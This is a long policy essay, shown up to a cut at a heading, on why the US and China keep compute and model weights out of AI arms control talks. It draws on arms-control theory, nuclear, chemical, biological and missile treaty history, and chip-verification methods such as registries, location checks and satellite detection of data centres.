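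A less hopeful explanation is that both governments removed everything they guard from the AI agenda, leaving only incident warnings. The agenda does not change who has chips, and it leaves model weights with their developers. In the trade talks, Bessent and He similarly limited their planned tariff cuts, on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, to products that neither country considers strategic, such as farm and consumer goods.

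The understanding on military AI fits this explanation least well, because the presidents discussed the one asset that civilian agreements exclude by name. But they discussed it only as a principle, and American policy already calls for human judgement over the use of force. Their promise was unwritten and defined no terms, so neither army had to give anything up.

The second explanation fits more of the record so far, although the channel is only about ten weeks old and the public statements do not specify how it will work. An agreed definition of a reportable incident would be a good test. If each government had to report an escaped agent within a day, for example, it would owe the other information about failures inside its own laboratories. Neither has accepted such a duty in the published results of these summits. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, when the tariff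 truce will also take up some of their time.

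## What theory says about limiting assets that states guard

Research on arms control offers one explanation for why the United States and China have kept limits on compute and model weights out of their talks. The explanation concerns what inspectors would learn, not how governments label these assets.

### Enough access to catch cheating, but not too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Coe and Vaynman ask why states spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016 when rivals could, in principle, have negotiated the outcome that arming would produce and saved the money. Because a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in, Coe and Vaynman consider the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete. It is harder to explain why states refuse inspections.

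Their answer is that inspectors learn more than whether the state is complying. Someone who checks a base for banned missiles also sees its defences and its other weapons, and the inspecting state could use that knowledge to attack or to arm more effectively. A deal therefore has to meet two conditions. In simplified form, the first is:

(s + p × (1 − s)) × R ≥ s × G − c

A secret weapons programme costs c and succeeds in a given period with probability s. If it has not yet succeeded, monitors catch it with probability p. G is the weapon's value to the cheater, compared with being caught and punished. R is what the cheater loses when the deal collapses. The deal also collapses if the programme succeeds, because the new weapon then becomes known. Cheating brings no net gain as long as the left side is at least as large as the right.

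The second condition limits what inspectors may learn:

M + X ≤ T

The monitoring state could break the deal and exploit its inspectors' knowledge, and its payoff from doing so rises with the inspectors' access. The other state could expel the inspectors and arm openly. If the payoffs from these two options together exceed the total value of peace to both states, no way of sharing the benefits will keep both in the deal.

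Suppose two rivals consider banning a new weapon. With invented numbers, a secret programme costs 2 and has one chance in five of succeeding, the weapon is worth 50, and the deal's collapse would cost the cheater 10:

(0.2 + 0.8p) × 10 ≥ 0.2 × 50 − 2, so p ≥ 0.75

If the chance of detection equals the share of relevant sites that inspectors can see, they need access to 75% of them. Now let peace be worth 100 in total, X be 38, and M be 52 plus 0.2 for each percentage point of access, a:

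52 + 0.2a + 38 ≤ 100, so a ≤ 50

Inspectors need to see at least 75% of the sites to have a 75% chance of detection, but they may see at most 50%, so there is no deal, although both states would gain from one. If a better method gives inspectors the same chance of detection after seeing only 30% of the sites, the states can agree on any level of access between 30% and 50%.

In the example, one state inspects the other. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that the main results also hold when both states may arm. If the second state in the example would tolerate 60% access, the old method would still need more access than either state accepts.

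In the model, a deal is always possible if inspectors learn nothing that their government can exploit, however great the temptation to cheat. Under perfect monitoring, a deal gives a cheater no greater head start than it would have had without one. On this theory, therefore, an asset's military value is not enough to rule out a limit on it. The obstacle is what a state must reveal to prove that it is keeping the limit.

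### Three assets, three trade-offs

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) relates this trade-off to two properties of a technology. If outsiders cannot easily tell its military from its civilian uses, inspectors need more access. If armed forces and the economy use it widely, each inspection exposes more, including commercial secrets that a competitor could copy. Vaynman and Volpe say technologies with both problems are in a "dead zone" for arms control. Of the 24 technologies they studied, they put cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and modern space technology in this zone. Only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has major verification problems.

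Their study leaves out components such as microprocessors, so it does not test the theory on AI chips. The theory has mixed implications for compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that most AI chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centres. Inspectors could count chips there without learning much about what the chips do. To check compliance with a rule on training, they would need to learn more. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), they might re-run a computation to confirm that it happened as stated.

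Even counting a state's assets can expose information it wants to protect. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that inspectors in a data centre could learn about its hardware, that hardware's weaknesses and the site's security systems. Coe and Vaynman expect this exposure to matter less at sites that civilian firms run and that have no national security role. It matters most at military sites, where Barnett expects states to resist having their chips tracked. Without access to those sites, a rival cannot rule out a hidden cluster.

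The level of a compute limit also affects how much access inspectors need. Coe and Vaynman observe that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less scrutiny than a ban, because a few hidden weapons change the balance less than they would under a ban. Likewise, a cap that leaves each side a million chips could tolerate some error in the count, but a ban on training above a certain size could not if a few thousand hidden chips were enough to violate it.

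Limits on model weights are much harder to verify. According to Barnett, developers create many copies during training, on different chips and at successive stages, and nobody has found a way to prove to another state that every copy is gone. Inspectors could search most of a country's data centres and still miss a disk that holds one. If they had to examine a model to establish what it can do, they might also learn enough to imitate it. In the example's terms, p stays low at any level of access, while M rises quickly as access increases.

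Limiting weights therefore looks workable mainly before they exist, by limiting the compute used to train them. Barnett makes a similar argument, on the grounds that a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can then run on a handful.

For military AI, Vaynman and Volpe expect "insurmountable challenges". A targeting model may look like a civilian one from outside, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings, which may use techniques that also serve many other weapons. Even that access might not be enough. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that methods for interpreting neural networks are too immature to give evidence that all experts would accept.

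Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour instead of capabilities, since outsiders can observe the effects of an action without seeing the system behind it. But outsiders can respond only after the damage is done, and some behaviour leaves no visible trace. A ban on attacking satellites would be easier to check than the human control that Trump and Xi reportedly endorsed in Shenzhen, because a missile strike has the same visible effects whether or not an officer approved it.

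### What the security label does

Securitisation theory comes closer to the idea that classification itself matters. It treats security as a status that people give to an issue. If political leaders succeed in presenting something as a threat to survival, they can take measures that ordinary politics would not allow. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde set out the theory in 1998, and *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) applies it to AI policy in the United States, the EU and China.

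A speech claiming that national survival is at stake works only if the audience accepts the claim. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) counts the public and legislatures among possible audiences, and adds that security agencies can shape the outcome by classifying information and restricting who takes part. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of American AI policy, describes how a choice with several reasonable answers becomes a question of national survival, which makes regulation hard to defend. AI companies have adopted the same language in their submissions to the US government.

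RUSI regards the June 2026 directive to Anthropic as an example, and the case fits the theory well. But RUSI also notes that OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it feared people would misuse the model for disinformation. Developers were restricting access to models long before the US government claimed that power, so a security label can't explain all of the restriction.

Coe and Vaynman's model helps to explain one way securitisation could make a treaty less likely. Suppose a government declares commercial data centres vital to national security and then moves intelligence work into them. The chips are the same, but inspectors would now be near secrets, so M is higher at every level of access. Even though officials first applied the label for political reasons, it would have created a real military reason to refuse inspection.

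Under this theory, states can still reach agreements about something they have labeled a security issue. Governments treated nuclear weapons as a matter of survival and still negotiated about them. Much depends on the threat that leaders name. If they describe AI as a weapon in a rival's hands, voters will expect them to stay ahead, but if they describe it as a danger to both countries, the exceptional powers they gain could help them make a deal quickly.

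*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* finds another limit to the theory, which explains how AI got onto the security agenda better than it explains what institutions then do about it. "Security" can also mean different things in different countries. In China it covers social stability and national development, and the state responds to threats to either with broad regulation. A Chinese security label may therefore be weaker evidence of Beijing's position on arms control than an American label is of Washington's.

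### Promises with a way out

A deal that inspectors can verify may still fail if its parties can exempt themselves from it. A state that leaves chips idle gives up their use now in return for its rival's restraint later. If the rival can leave at will, its promise lasts only as long as restraint suits it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because both states would gain from the promise but neither can make it believable.

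*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) examines how a cap on training compute might end. It assumes that China and the NATO members have joined, that some states with less compute have not, and that a violator would mainly risk its reputation. The existing treaties it surveys, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, mostly regulate how a single state may leave. None specifies when the whole treaty should end because it has achieved its purpose.

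Many arms control treaties let a party withdraw when "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. Finke rates such a clause high on preserving sovereignty, but low on tracking the real level of risk and on letting others tell whether its conditions have been met. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and leaves states some freedom, but it expires on schedule even if AI has become more dangerous. Finke recommends an initial period of five years, during which a new organisation proposes conditions for raising the cap. A state could withdraw with four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

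Finke bases the notice period on how quickly a frontier data centre can be built, so that signatories can respond before an outsider catches up. The fastest so far took about four months. A short notice period suits a state that wants to leave, but the remaining states would prefer a long one, because a state that complied by switching off chips can switch them on again the day its notice expires. Finke would include no withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

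Removing the exits might not solve the problem, though. Finke expects states whose view of AI may change quickly to want a plausible way out, and thinks they are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. Easy exit therefore makes states more willing to join a treaty, but it also makes the treaty less valuable once it is in force.

Self-judging security exceptions create a subtler problem than withdrawal. A state that withdraws does so openly and releases the others too, while one that invokes an exception stays in the agreement and keeps its benefits. If inspectors find an undeclared cluster, the government can call it a security matter, and the discovery no longer proves a violation. In the earlier example, monitors had to catch at least 75% of secret programmes. If the state could excuse one discovery in three, even perfect monitoring would lead to punishment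 in only 67% of cases, so no amount of access would be enough. Compensation for the other parties, as in the non-violation claims discussed at the WTO, would restore part of the deterrent.

### Cause or symptom

According to the rival view, governments call an asset a sovereign interest because it gives them power, and they would refuse to limit it whatever it was called. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, writes that it is easy to invent treaties that would solve political problems, but that such treaties wrongly assume hostile states would limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. It draws on Colin Gray's 1992 book *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail*. It also complains that the US government is reluctant to act when opponents break agreements. If that is true, even the best inspections do little to deter cheating.

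American behaviour gives the rival view some support. An essay in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argues that US leaders have favoured arms control when they believed it would secure an American advantage. *High vs. Low AGI* accepts that treating AI as a security matter would be increasingly justified if it could give a state a decisive military advantage, whatever political actors had said about it before.

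Even rivals can accept limits if they fear the same thing. Finke argues that states accepted international nuclear inspections, which they might otherwise have seen as conflicting with their sovereignty, because they strongly believed in the danger of nuclear war. Barnett thinks leaders might similarly accept intrusive checks on AI if the alternative looked like a race to catastrophe. In the worked example, if both states come to fear the weapon itself and its value to a cheater falls from 50 to 30, the required chance of detection drops from 75% to 25%, and the old inspection method is good enough.

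*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about superintelligence. It argues that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed because of the trade-off between transparency and security, but that control of superintelligence could work even if the trade-off is less than ideal.

It is less certain that frightening events produce this change of mind. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, doubts that the Cold War's false alarms made governments much more open to arms control. The alarm over Mythos in 2026 helped bring about talks with China, but it did not lead to limits on models or chips.

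Three explanations are therefore in play, and they predict different things.

| If this happened | The label is the cause | Rivalry is the cause | Monitoring is the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies negotiated over the same asset | They would refuse limits, as rivals do | They would accept limits more readily | They would accept limits more readily, because exposure to a friend costs less |
| Relations between rivals improved | Refusal would persist | Limits would become negotiable | Some movement, if secrets became less dangerous to share |
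| A government dropped the label while rivalry stayed the same | Limits would become negotiable | No change | No change, unless secrets also left the site |
| Inspectors got a less intrusive method | No change | No change | A deal could become possible |
| Both sides came to fear the asset | No change while the label stayed | Limits would become negotiable | A deal would need less access |

Evidence from allies cannot distinguish the rivalry explanation from the monitoring explanation, because both predict the same result. The introduction of a new inspection method could, and there are some cases of this in earlier arms control. The effect of a label is the hardest to isolate, because governments seldom change a label while everything else stays the same. The best available evidence for that effect is a refusal that continues after its original reason has gone, or that applies to allies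 and rivals alike.

### What the models leave out

Coe and Vaynman treat each state as a single actor that can decide to open its sites to inspection. In the United States, the government would have to open sites that belong mostly to five companies. Civilian ownership should make inspection less dangerous for the armed forces, but a company may still oppose inspection to protect trade secrets that its government would be willing to risk. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint and thinks they could use their own systems to influence public opinion. The companies and the government may also want different things, as in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

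The theory also leaves out changes of government. Vaynman's 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, argues, according to the New Books Network, that uncertainty from leadership transitions or social unrest can open the way to arms control between adversaries. The American position on military AI declarations changed with the president, so a model that gives a country one fixed set of interests will miss important shifts like this one.

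The inequalities also assume that the numbers are fixed and known to both sides, but AI research keeps changing them. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that takes 90,000 chips today would take 10,000 in two years at the lowest rate and 25 at the highest, few enough to fit in an ordinary office. Governments could agree on a level of access that satisfies both conditions when they sign, then find two years later that inspectors need to see far more.

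## What earlier arms control shows

Since 1945, governments have sometimes accepted and sometimes refused binding control over closely guarded weapons and materials. If Coe and Vaynman's monitoring model is right, these decisions should depend more on what inspectors would have learned than on the asset's value.

### Nuclear material

In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb, starting with uranium mines. Under his plan, no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States, then the only nuclear power, would give up its bombs once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed that states ban and destroy the weapons first and discuss control afterward.

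Each plan required the other side to take the larger risk first. The Soviet Union also had a secret bomb programme that foreign managers and inspectors would have uncovered. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, leaves nuclear plants under national control. States without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and all parties undertake to exchange equipment and knowledge. States must exercise this right in line with their promise not to build weapons, and governments still dispute whether it includes enriching uranium.

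The inspections rely on bookkeeping. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), better known as INFCIRC/153, is the model for the agreements that these states sign. Each state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and inspectors check them with their own measurements. For each part of a plant they work out:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments and losses − closing stock

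The International Atomic Energy Agency may ask states only for the minimum information it needs. A state can show the agency's inspectors sensitive plans on its own premises instead of sending them to the agency's headquarters in Vienna.

Paragraph 14 lets a state take material out of inspection for a military use that the treaty does not forbid, such as a submarine reactor. The state must declare that it will not use the material in weapons, and must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition. The agency must agree to the timing and reporting, but its agreement "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity".

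*Six Questions on Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (Mayhew, 2023) reports that the IAEA's Director General had wanted the agency's Board of Governors to approve each arrangement. Governments on the drafting committee refused, on the grounds that no member should be able to block a use the treaty allowed. *Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (Rauf, 2025) attributes the paragraph mainly to Italy and West Germany and calls it a loophole, because submarines can run on weapon-grade uranium and inspectors would lose track of the fuel. Both countries were American allies, but the Soviet Union was also a member of the agency whose inspectors they wanted to keep out.

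More than fifty years later, no state has concluded a paragraph 14 arrangement. South Korea, Australia and Brazil are in talks, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report* (November 2026). A South Korean official told the newspaper that the main challenge is to verify that no material goes to weapons while protecting military secrets. States also disagree about who should decide how the agency monitors the fuel. In September, Britain, Australia and the United States rejected China's objections to Australia's submarines as "political interference", in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026). At the Board in November, China argued that all member states should decide how the Korean fuel is monitored, while the United States said the agency could negotiate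 with Seoul itself, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. The drafters of 1972 had left this dispute unresolved, which helped them reach agreement.

The NPT does not require the five states it recognises as nuclear powers to accept any inspections. Industrialised states without nuclear weapons resented this, and by the late 1960s their objections had become a serious obstacle to the treaty, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts. In 1967 President Johnson therefore offered to open American nuclear sites to the same inspections those states would face, except sites with "direct national security significance".

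The resulting agreement, reproduced by FAS, an American science policy group, lets the United States draw up the list of eligible sites and change it at any time. The IAEA chooses which of those sites to inspect. The United States can also withdraw material from inspection by giving notice. According to the preamble, the agreement is meant to show other countries that inspections would not put them at a commercial disadvantage. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission says the same exclusion applies to the American version of the Additional Protocol, a later agreement that gives inspectors wider access. The United States thus accepted inspection only where it judged that inspectors would learn nothing important.

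### Chemical weapons and the challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 binds strong and weak members alike. States declare their stocks and relevant plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects them. The OPCW had carried out 3,518 chemical weapons inspections by the end of August 2025, according to a document published by UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. OPCW members had destroyed 74 former production facilities and converted 23 to peaceful use.

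A member can also demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The rules are on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. Suppose one state suspects another of storing nerve agent at a missile base:

1. The accuser sends the OPCW the site's coordinates and the grounds for its suspicion. The organisation's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes a three-quarters majority.
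2. The accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country.
3. Within 12 hours of their arrival, it begins to record every vehicle that leaves the base. The inspectors later watch the exits themselves.
4. If the accused state rejects the boundary that the accuser drew, it proposes a wider one and takes the inspectors there within 36 hours of their arrival. The two sides then have up to 72 hours to agree, after which the wider boundary stands.
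5. The inspectors must get inside no later than 108 hours after arriving. They then have up to 84 hours on the site, unless both sides agree to more.

Once inspectors are inside, "managed access" lets the accused state limit what they see. It can cover equipment, remove papers, log off computers and restrict sample analysis to testing for listed chemicals. At the missile base, it might cover the guidance systems and let the inspectors choose three of ten bunkers to inspect. If the nerve agent is in one of the ten, they have a 30% chance of choosing that bunker.

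Under the convention, a state that withholds something from inspectors must make "every reasonable effort" to resolve the suspicion another way, for example by partly removing a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. The state can cite national security to limit what inspectors see, but not to refuse the inspection altogether or to conceal a violation.

Managed access replaced a more demanding proposal. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at short notice, but it later worried about its own secret sites. Britain tried managed access in practice inspections at its military bases, and the negotiators adopted it. This is the best historical example of a less intrusive method helping to make a treaty possible. However, the Cold War ended during the same years, so better relations may have mattered just as much.

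As of 2021, no state had ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites. According to SIPRI, observers thought the OPCW had eliminated Syria's declared weapons programme by 2016, but investigators later proved that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. Review conferences have repeatedly asked the OPCW's staff to be ready for a challenge inspection (OPCW, 2025). But American law lets the president refuse one that he thinks may threaten national security, so nobody knows whether the procedure would work against a major power.

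### The biological protocol of 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but contains no verification measures, as Whitehair and Brugger explain in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. From 1995 a group of its members negotiated a protocol to add declarations, visits and investigations. In July 2001, delegates speaking for over 50 of about 55 participating states supported the chairman's draft, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*. The United States rejected the draft on 25 July.

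The American negotiator Donald Mahley gave the reasons in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). Chemical weapons plants need special equipment because the ingredients are toxic and corrosive, and for economic reasons there are few such plants. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be turned to weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands or tens of thousands of relevant sites, which changed often. States would declare a nearly random selection of these sites, and inspectors would visit a random sample of those. Mahley said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not have produced useful, accurate or complete information.

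He also described the damage that visits could do. The United States had the largest declared biodefence programme, so it had the most military secrets at risk. A firm's production capacity could reveal the size of its market, and the layout of its equipment could reveal how it kept costs down. A company that used the draft's protections to hide such information might look guilty, and a competitor could exploit the suspicion. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, visits were unlikely to detect violations at any level of access, but the secrets they exposed could do serious harm.

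*The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) calls the rejection a "huge mistake" in its subtitle. Supporters of the protocol wanted declarations, visits and investigations to reinforce one another, so that a government planning a secret programme could never be sure of hiding it, though they did not expect inspectors to find every weapon. James Leonard, a former American negotiator, told a congressional hearing two weeks before the rejection that the United States would be safer with an imperfect protocol than without one, according to the introduction to Mahley's testimony, *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001).

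Washington also rejected further negotiations on a protocol of this kind (Rissanen 2001, *United States Rejects Protocol*). This refusal is harder to defend than its objections to one draft. Mahley's argument about the number of sites is stronger than his argument about commercial secrets, because chemical companies also have secrets and had accepted inspections.

The United States may not have been the only obstacle. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group that followed the talks, some delegates suspected that others were endorsing the text for easy credit, knowing that the United States was about to reject it. Some governments also wanted the deal to end export controls on biotechnology, a demand the United States and its allies would have refused.

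### Missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two states had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice and kept watch outside one missile factory in each country for 13 years. As with chemical weapons, the United States had demanded very broad inspections, then asked for less once the Soviet Union seemed willing to accept them.

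New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, under its counting rules. Each state could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile, and the hosts opened its front section with the warheads covered, so the inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

Monitoring helped make both treaties possible, but it could not preserve them when relations worsened. Neither treaty ended because inspections exposed too much. The INF inspections stopped in 2001, as scheduled. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in 2019. American officials also complained that the treaty did not bind China. New START's inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, blaming Western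 support for Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026, after the single five-year extension it allowed.

### What varied between the cases

| Case | Could inspectors count the asset? | Could states shield secrets? | Civilian benefit in return | Were the strongest states exempt? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan of 1946 | Yes, through mines and plants | Very little | Shared nuclear energy | No, but the United States would disarm last | Never adopted |
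| NPT inspections | Yes, by weight | Yes | Right to peaceful nuclear energy | Yes | In force |
| Chemical weapons | Mostly, through stocks and special plants | Yes, by managed access | Trade in chemicals | No | In force |
| Biological protocol | No | Too little, in the American view | Technical cooperation | No | Rejected in 2001 |
| INF Treaty | Yes | Yes | None | No | Ended in 2019 |
| New START | Yes | Yes | None | No | Expired in 2026 |

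In all four inspection systems that states adopted, inspectors could count most of what mattered and the inspected state could hide the rest. The two failures each lacked at least one of these conditions, which supports the monitoring model. A civilian benefit and an exemption for the strongest states helped produce the NPT, but the missile treaties had neither. The two rivals accepted limits in those treaties because each got equal limits from the other. Rivalry seems to have affected when the missile treaties began and ended more than whether they were possible.

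Six cases are too few to support firm rules, and two of them involve the same pair of states. The sample also leaves out treaties that officials never proposed because they expected a refusal. If officials avoided the assets that are hardest to control, the record makes control look easier than it is. Some of the unproposed treaties might have succeeded, but nobody can know how many.

### Comparing the cases with AI

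Compute is most like nuclear material. If a country starts the year with 100,000 advanced chips, imports 40,000, exports 5,000 and scraps 3,000, it should have 132,000 left. If inspectors find 131,200, 800 are unaccounted for, which is more than the 758 H100s that trigger the American remote-access rule. Chips should be easier to account for than uranium because they come in whole units and can carry serial numbers.

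An inspector can learn much less from a chip than from uranium. South Korea plans to make its submarine fuel from imported uranium enriched to no more than 20%, while weapons typically use uranium enriched to over 90%, so an inspector can tell from the material how close a state is to a bomb, whereas the chips used to train translation models and targeting models are physically the same.

Managed access would help inspectors check a limit on the number of chips, since they could count covered racks. It would help much less with a limit on training, because logging off the computers would hide what the inspectors had come to check. An operator could also stop a training run and erase the records in the five days between the first notice and the deadline for access, whereas nerve agent leaves traces that an operator may not be able to remove.

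Paragraph 14 suggests a compromise for military data centres. A state could report the total number of chips it had moved to military use without saying what they were used for. If other parties trusted that figure, they could check compliance with a national cap on compute, but not with a ban on certain training runs, because the state could carry out a banned run at an exempt site.

Model weights look more like biological weapons than chemical ones in how hard they would be to verify. Copies could be in any of thousands of buildings, like the facilities Mahley described. Someone could also carry a small model out of a site in a pocket, and the chemical weapons rules do not let inspectors search people as they leave. But a frontier training run still needs a large, recognisable site, as a chemical weapons plant does.

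None of these treaties offers a good model for checking how armed forces use AI. The INF Treaty identified missiles by physical features, namely range and type of launcher. The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closer, since it defines a weapon partly by purpose. A toxic chemical is legal if its type and quantity fit a permitted use, so a state cannot justify tonnes of nerve agent as medical research. The type and quantity of software reveal little about its purpose. For example, an army needs only one copy of a targeting model for a thousand drones. The states in the CCW talks have not found an equivalent test for software.

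### An IAEA for AI

Politicians and researchers began calling for an IAEA for AI in 2023. Belfield (2024) developed the idea in detail in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The proposed agency would set safety standards for frontier models, monitor companies and data centres, and promote access to the technology. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would bar states from importing advanced chips unless the agency had certified their regulation. Access to chips would be the incentive to comply, as access to peaceful nuclear energy is in the NPT.

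Critics object that states agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons but do not agree on the danger of AI. Belfield replies that key states already accept that frontier AI could pose serious security problems, and that tests of new models will supply better evidence. The alarm over Mythos only partly supports him, because it led to talks but not to limits.

Another objection is that AI is intangible. Belfield accepts this for a finished model but not for training, which needs enormous amounts of equipment and electricity. He adds that many steps in AI chip production have only one to three suppliers, while each controlled nuclear good has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He acknowledges that the case would weaken if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, reduced the need for large data centres.

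Some critics also consider the IAEA a failure. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside inspected sites until 1991, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise that withdrawal as legitimate, but North Korea still went on to test a bomb. Belfield answers that most assessments find the agency remarkably successful. Its inspections began with research reactors and small power reactors and grew over decades, and governments created the Additional Protocol after the discoveries in Iraq. An AI agency could start small too, though chips and models change much faster than reactors.

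The offer of chips gives the United States and China, the two states with the most compute, the least reason to join, because the United States controls much of the chip supply and China is building its own. The NPT could exempt the strongest states because its main purpose was to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. An AI agency that exempted the United States and China might slow the spread of frontier models, but it would not limit the countries that build most of them.

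The United States could make an offer like President Johnson's, opening its commercial data centres to inspectors except those with national security significance. Smaller countries might find that reassuring, as the industrialised states did in 1967. China probably would not, because Washington would decide which data centres were exempt.

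## What verification research shows about inspection without disclosure

The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* recounts that American inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, because the two missiles carried different arrangements of warheads. The inspectors learned little beyond which missile they were examining. AI has no comparable method for detecting in advance that a system will cause harm, but researchers have designed or tested methods for narrower questions, such as how many chips a state has and whether those chips are training a model.

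*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the research organisation RAND, divides verification into two tasks: checking that a state's declared computing is what the state claims, and checking that it has no undeclared computing. The paper describes six largely independent "layers" of evidence. Three use hardware: security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect these three to give some assurance with little preparation, but think the hardware needs substantial research before rivals could rely on it.

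### Counting and locating chips

A registry gives each advanced chip an identifier and records its location from manufacture to destruction. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares such a registry to nuclear material accounting. Each entry shows the chip's type, owner and site, but not the work it does. Registration would reveal little about a cloud company, because outsiders already know of most large data centres, but it would reveal the scale of an army's computing, which the army might want to hide.

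New chips are fairly easy to register because so few factories make them, but chips already sold are harder to register. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a taxonomy of verification and enforcement methods, reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

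A location check tests whether a registered chip is where its owner says it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its cryptographic key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that inspectors can use several servers, draw a circle around each, and look for the chip where the circles overlap. *5G CATS* (2026) points out that software and internet routing add irregular delays, so inspectors have to allow extra time. Allowing 20 milliseconds instead of 10 doubles the radius of each circle.

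*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a system for verifying the location of AI chips, using several dozen servers, would cost less than $1 million over several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) mentions a rudimentary prototype for the H100 and says that Nvidia was developing its own version. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips.

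The check can also work without revealing most of what it measures. In a design described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a device calculates its own position and reports only that it is in a permitted area. It can delay its replies so that the measurement is only just precise enough to confirm the country. A government could then prove that its chips were still in the country without disclosing which base they were in. But the check needs hardware that protects the chip's key. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, new chips would take more than a year to replace most of the existing stock, and inspectors can add the check only to older chips that they have already found.

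### Watching from outside

Satellite observation doesn't require the observed state's permission, so it requires no new disclosure. Analysts identify a large data centre in satellite images mainly by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and typically has large cooling towers or water-cooled plant, which is unusual for a building of its size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container with no distinctive cooling.

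Koopmanschap and Barten base their estimate of what satellites can find on one openly published classifier. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The sample is small, and intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records could help, but obtaining them requires the cooperation of utilities. The records also can't identify AI by themselves, because factories and cryptocurrency mines draw steady power too.

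### Recording what chips compute

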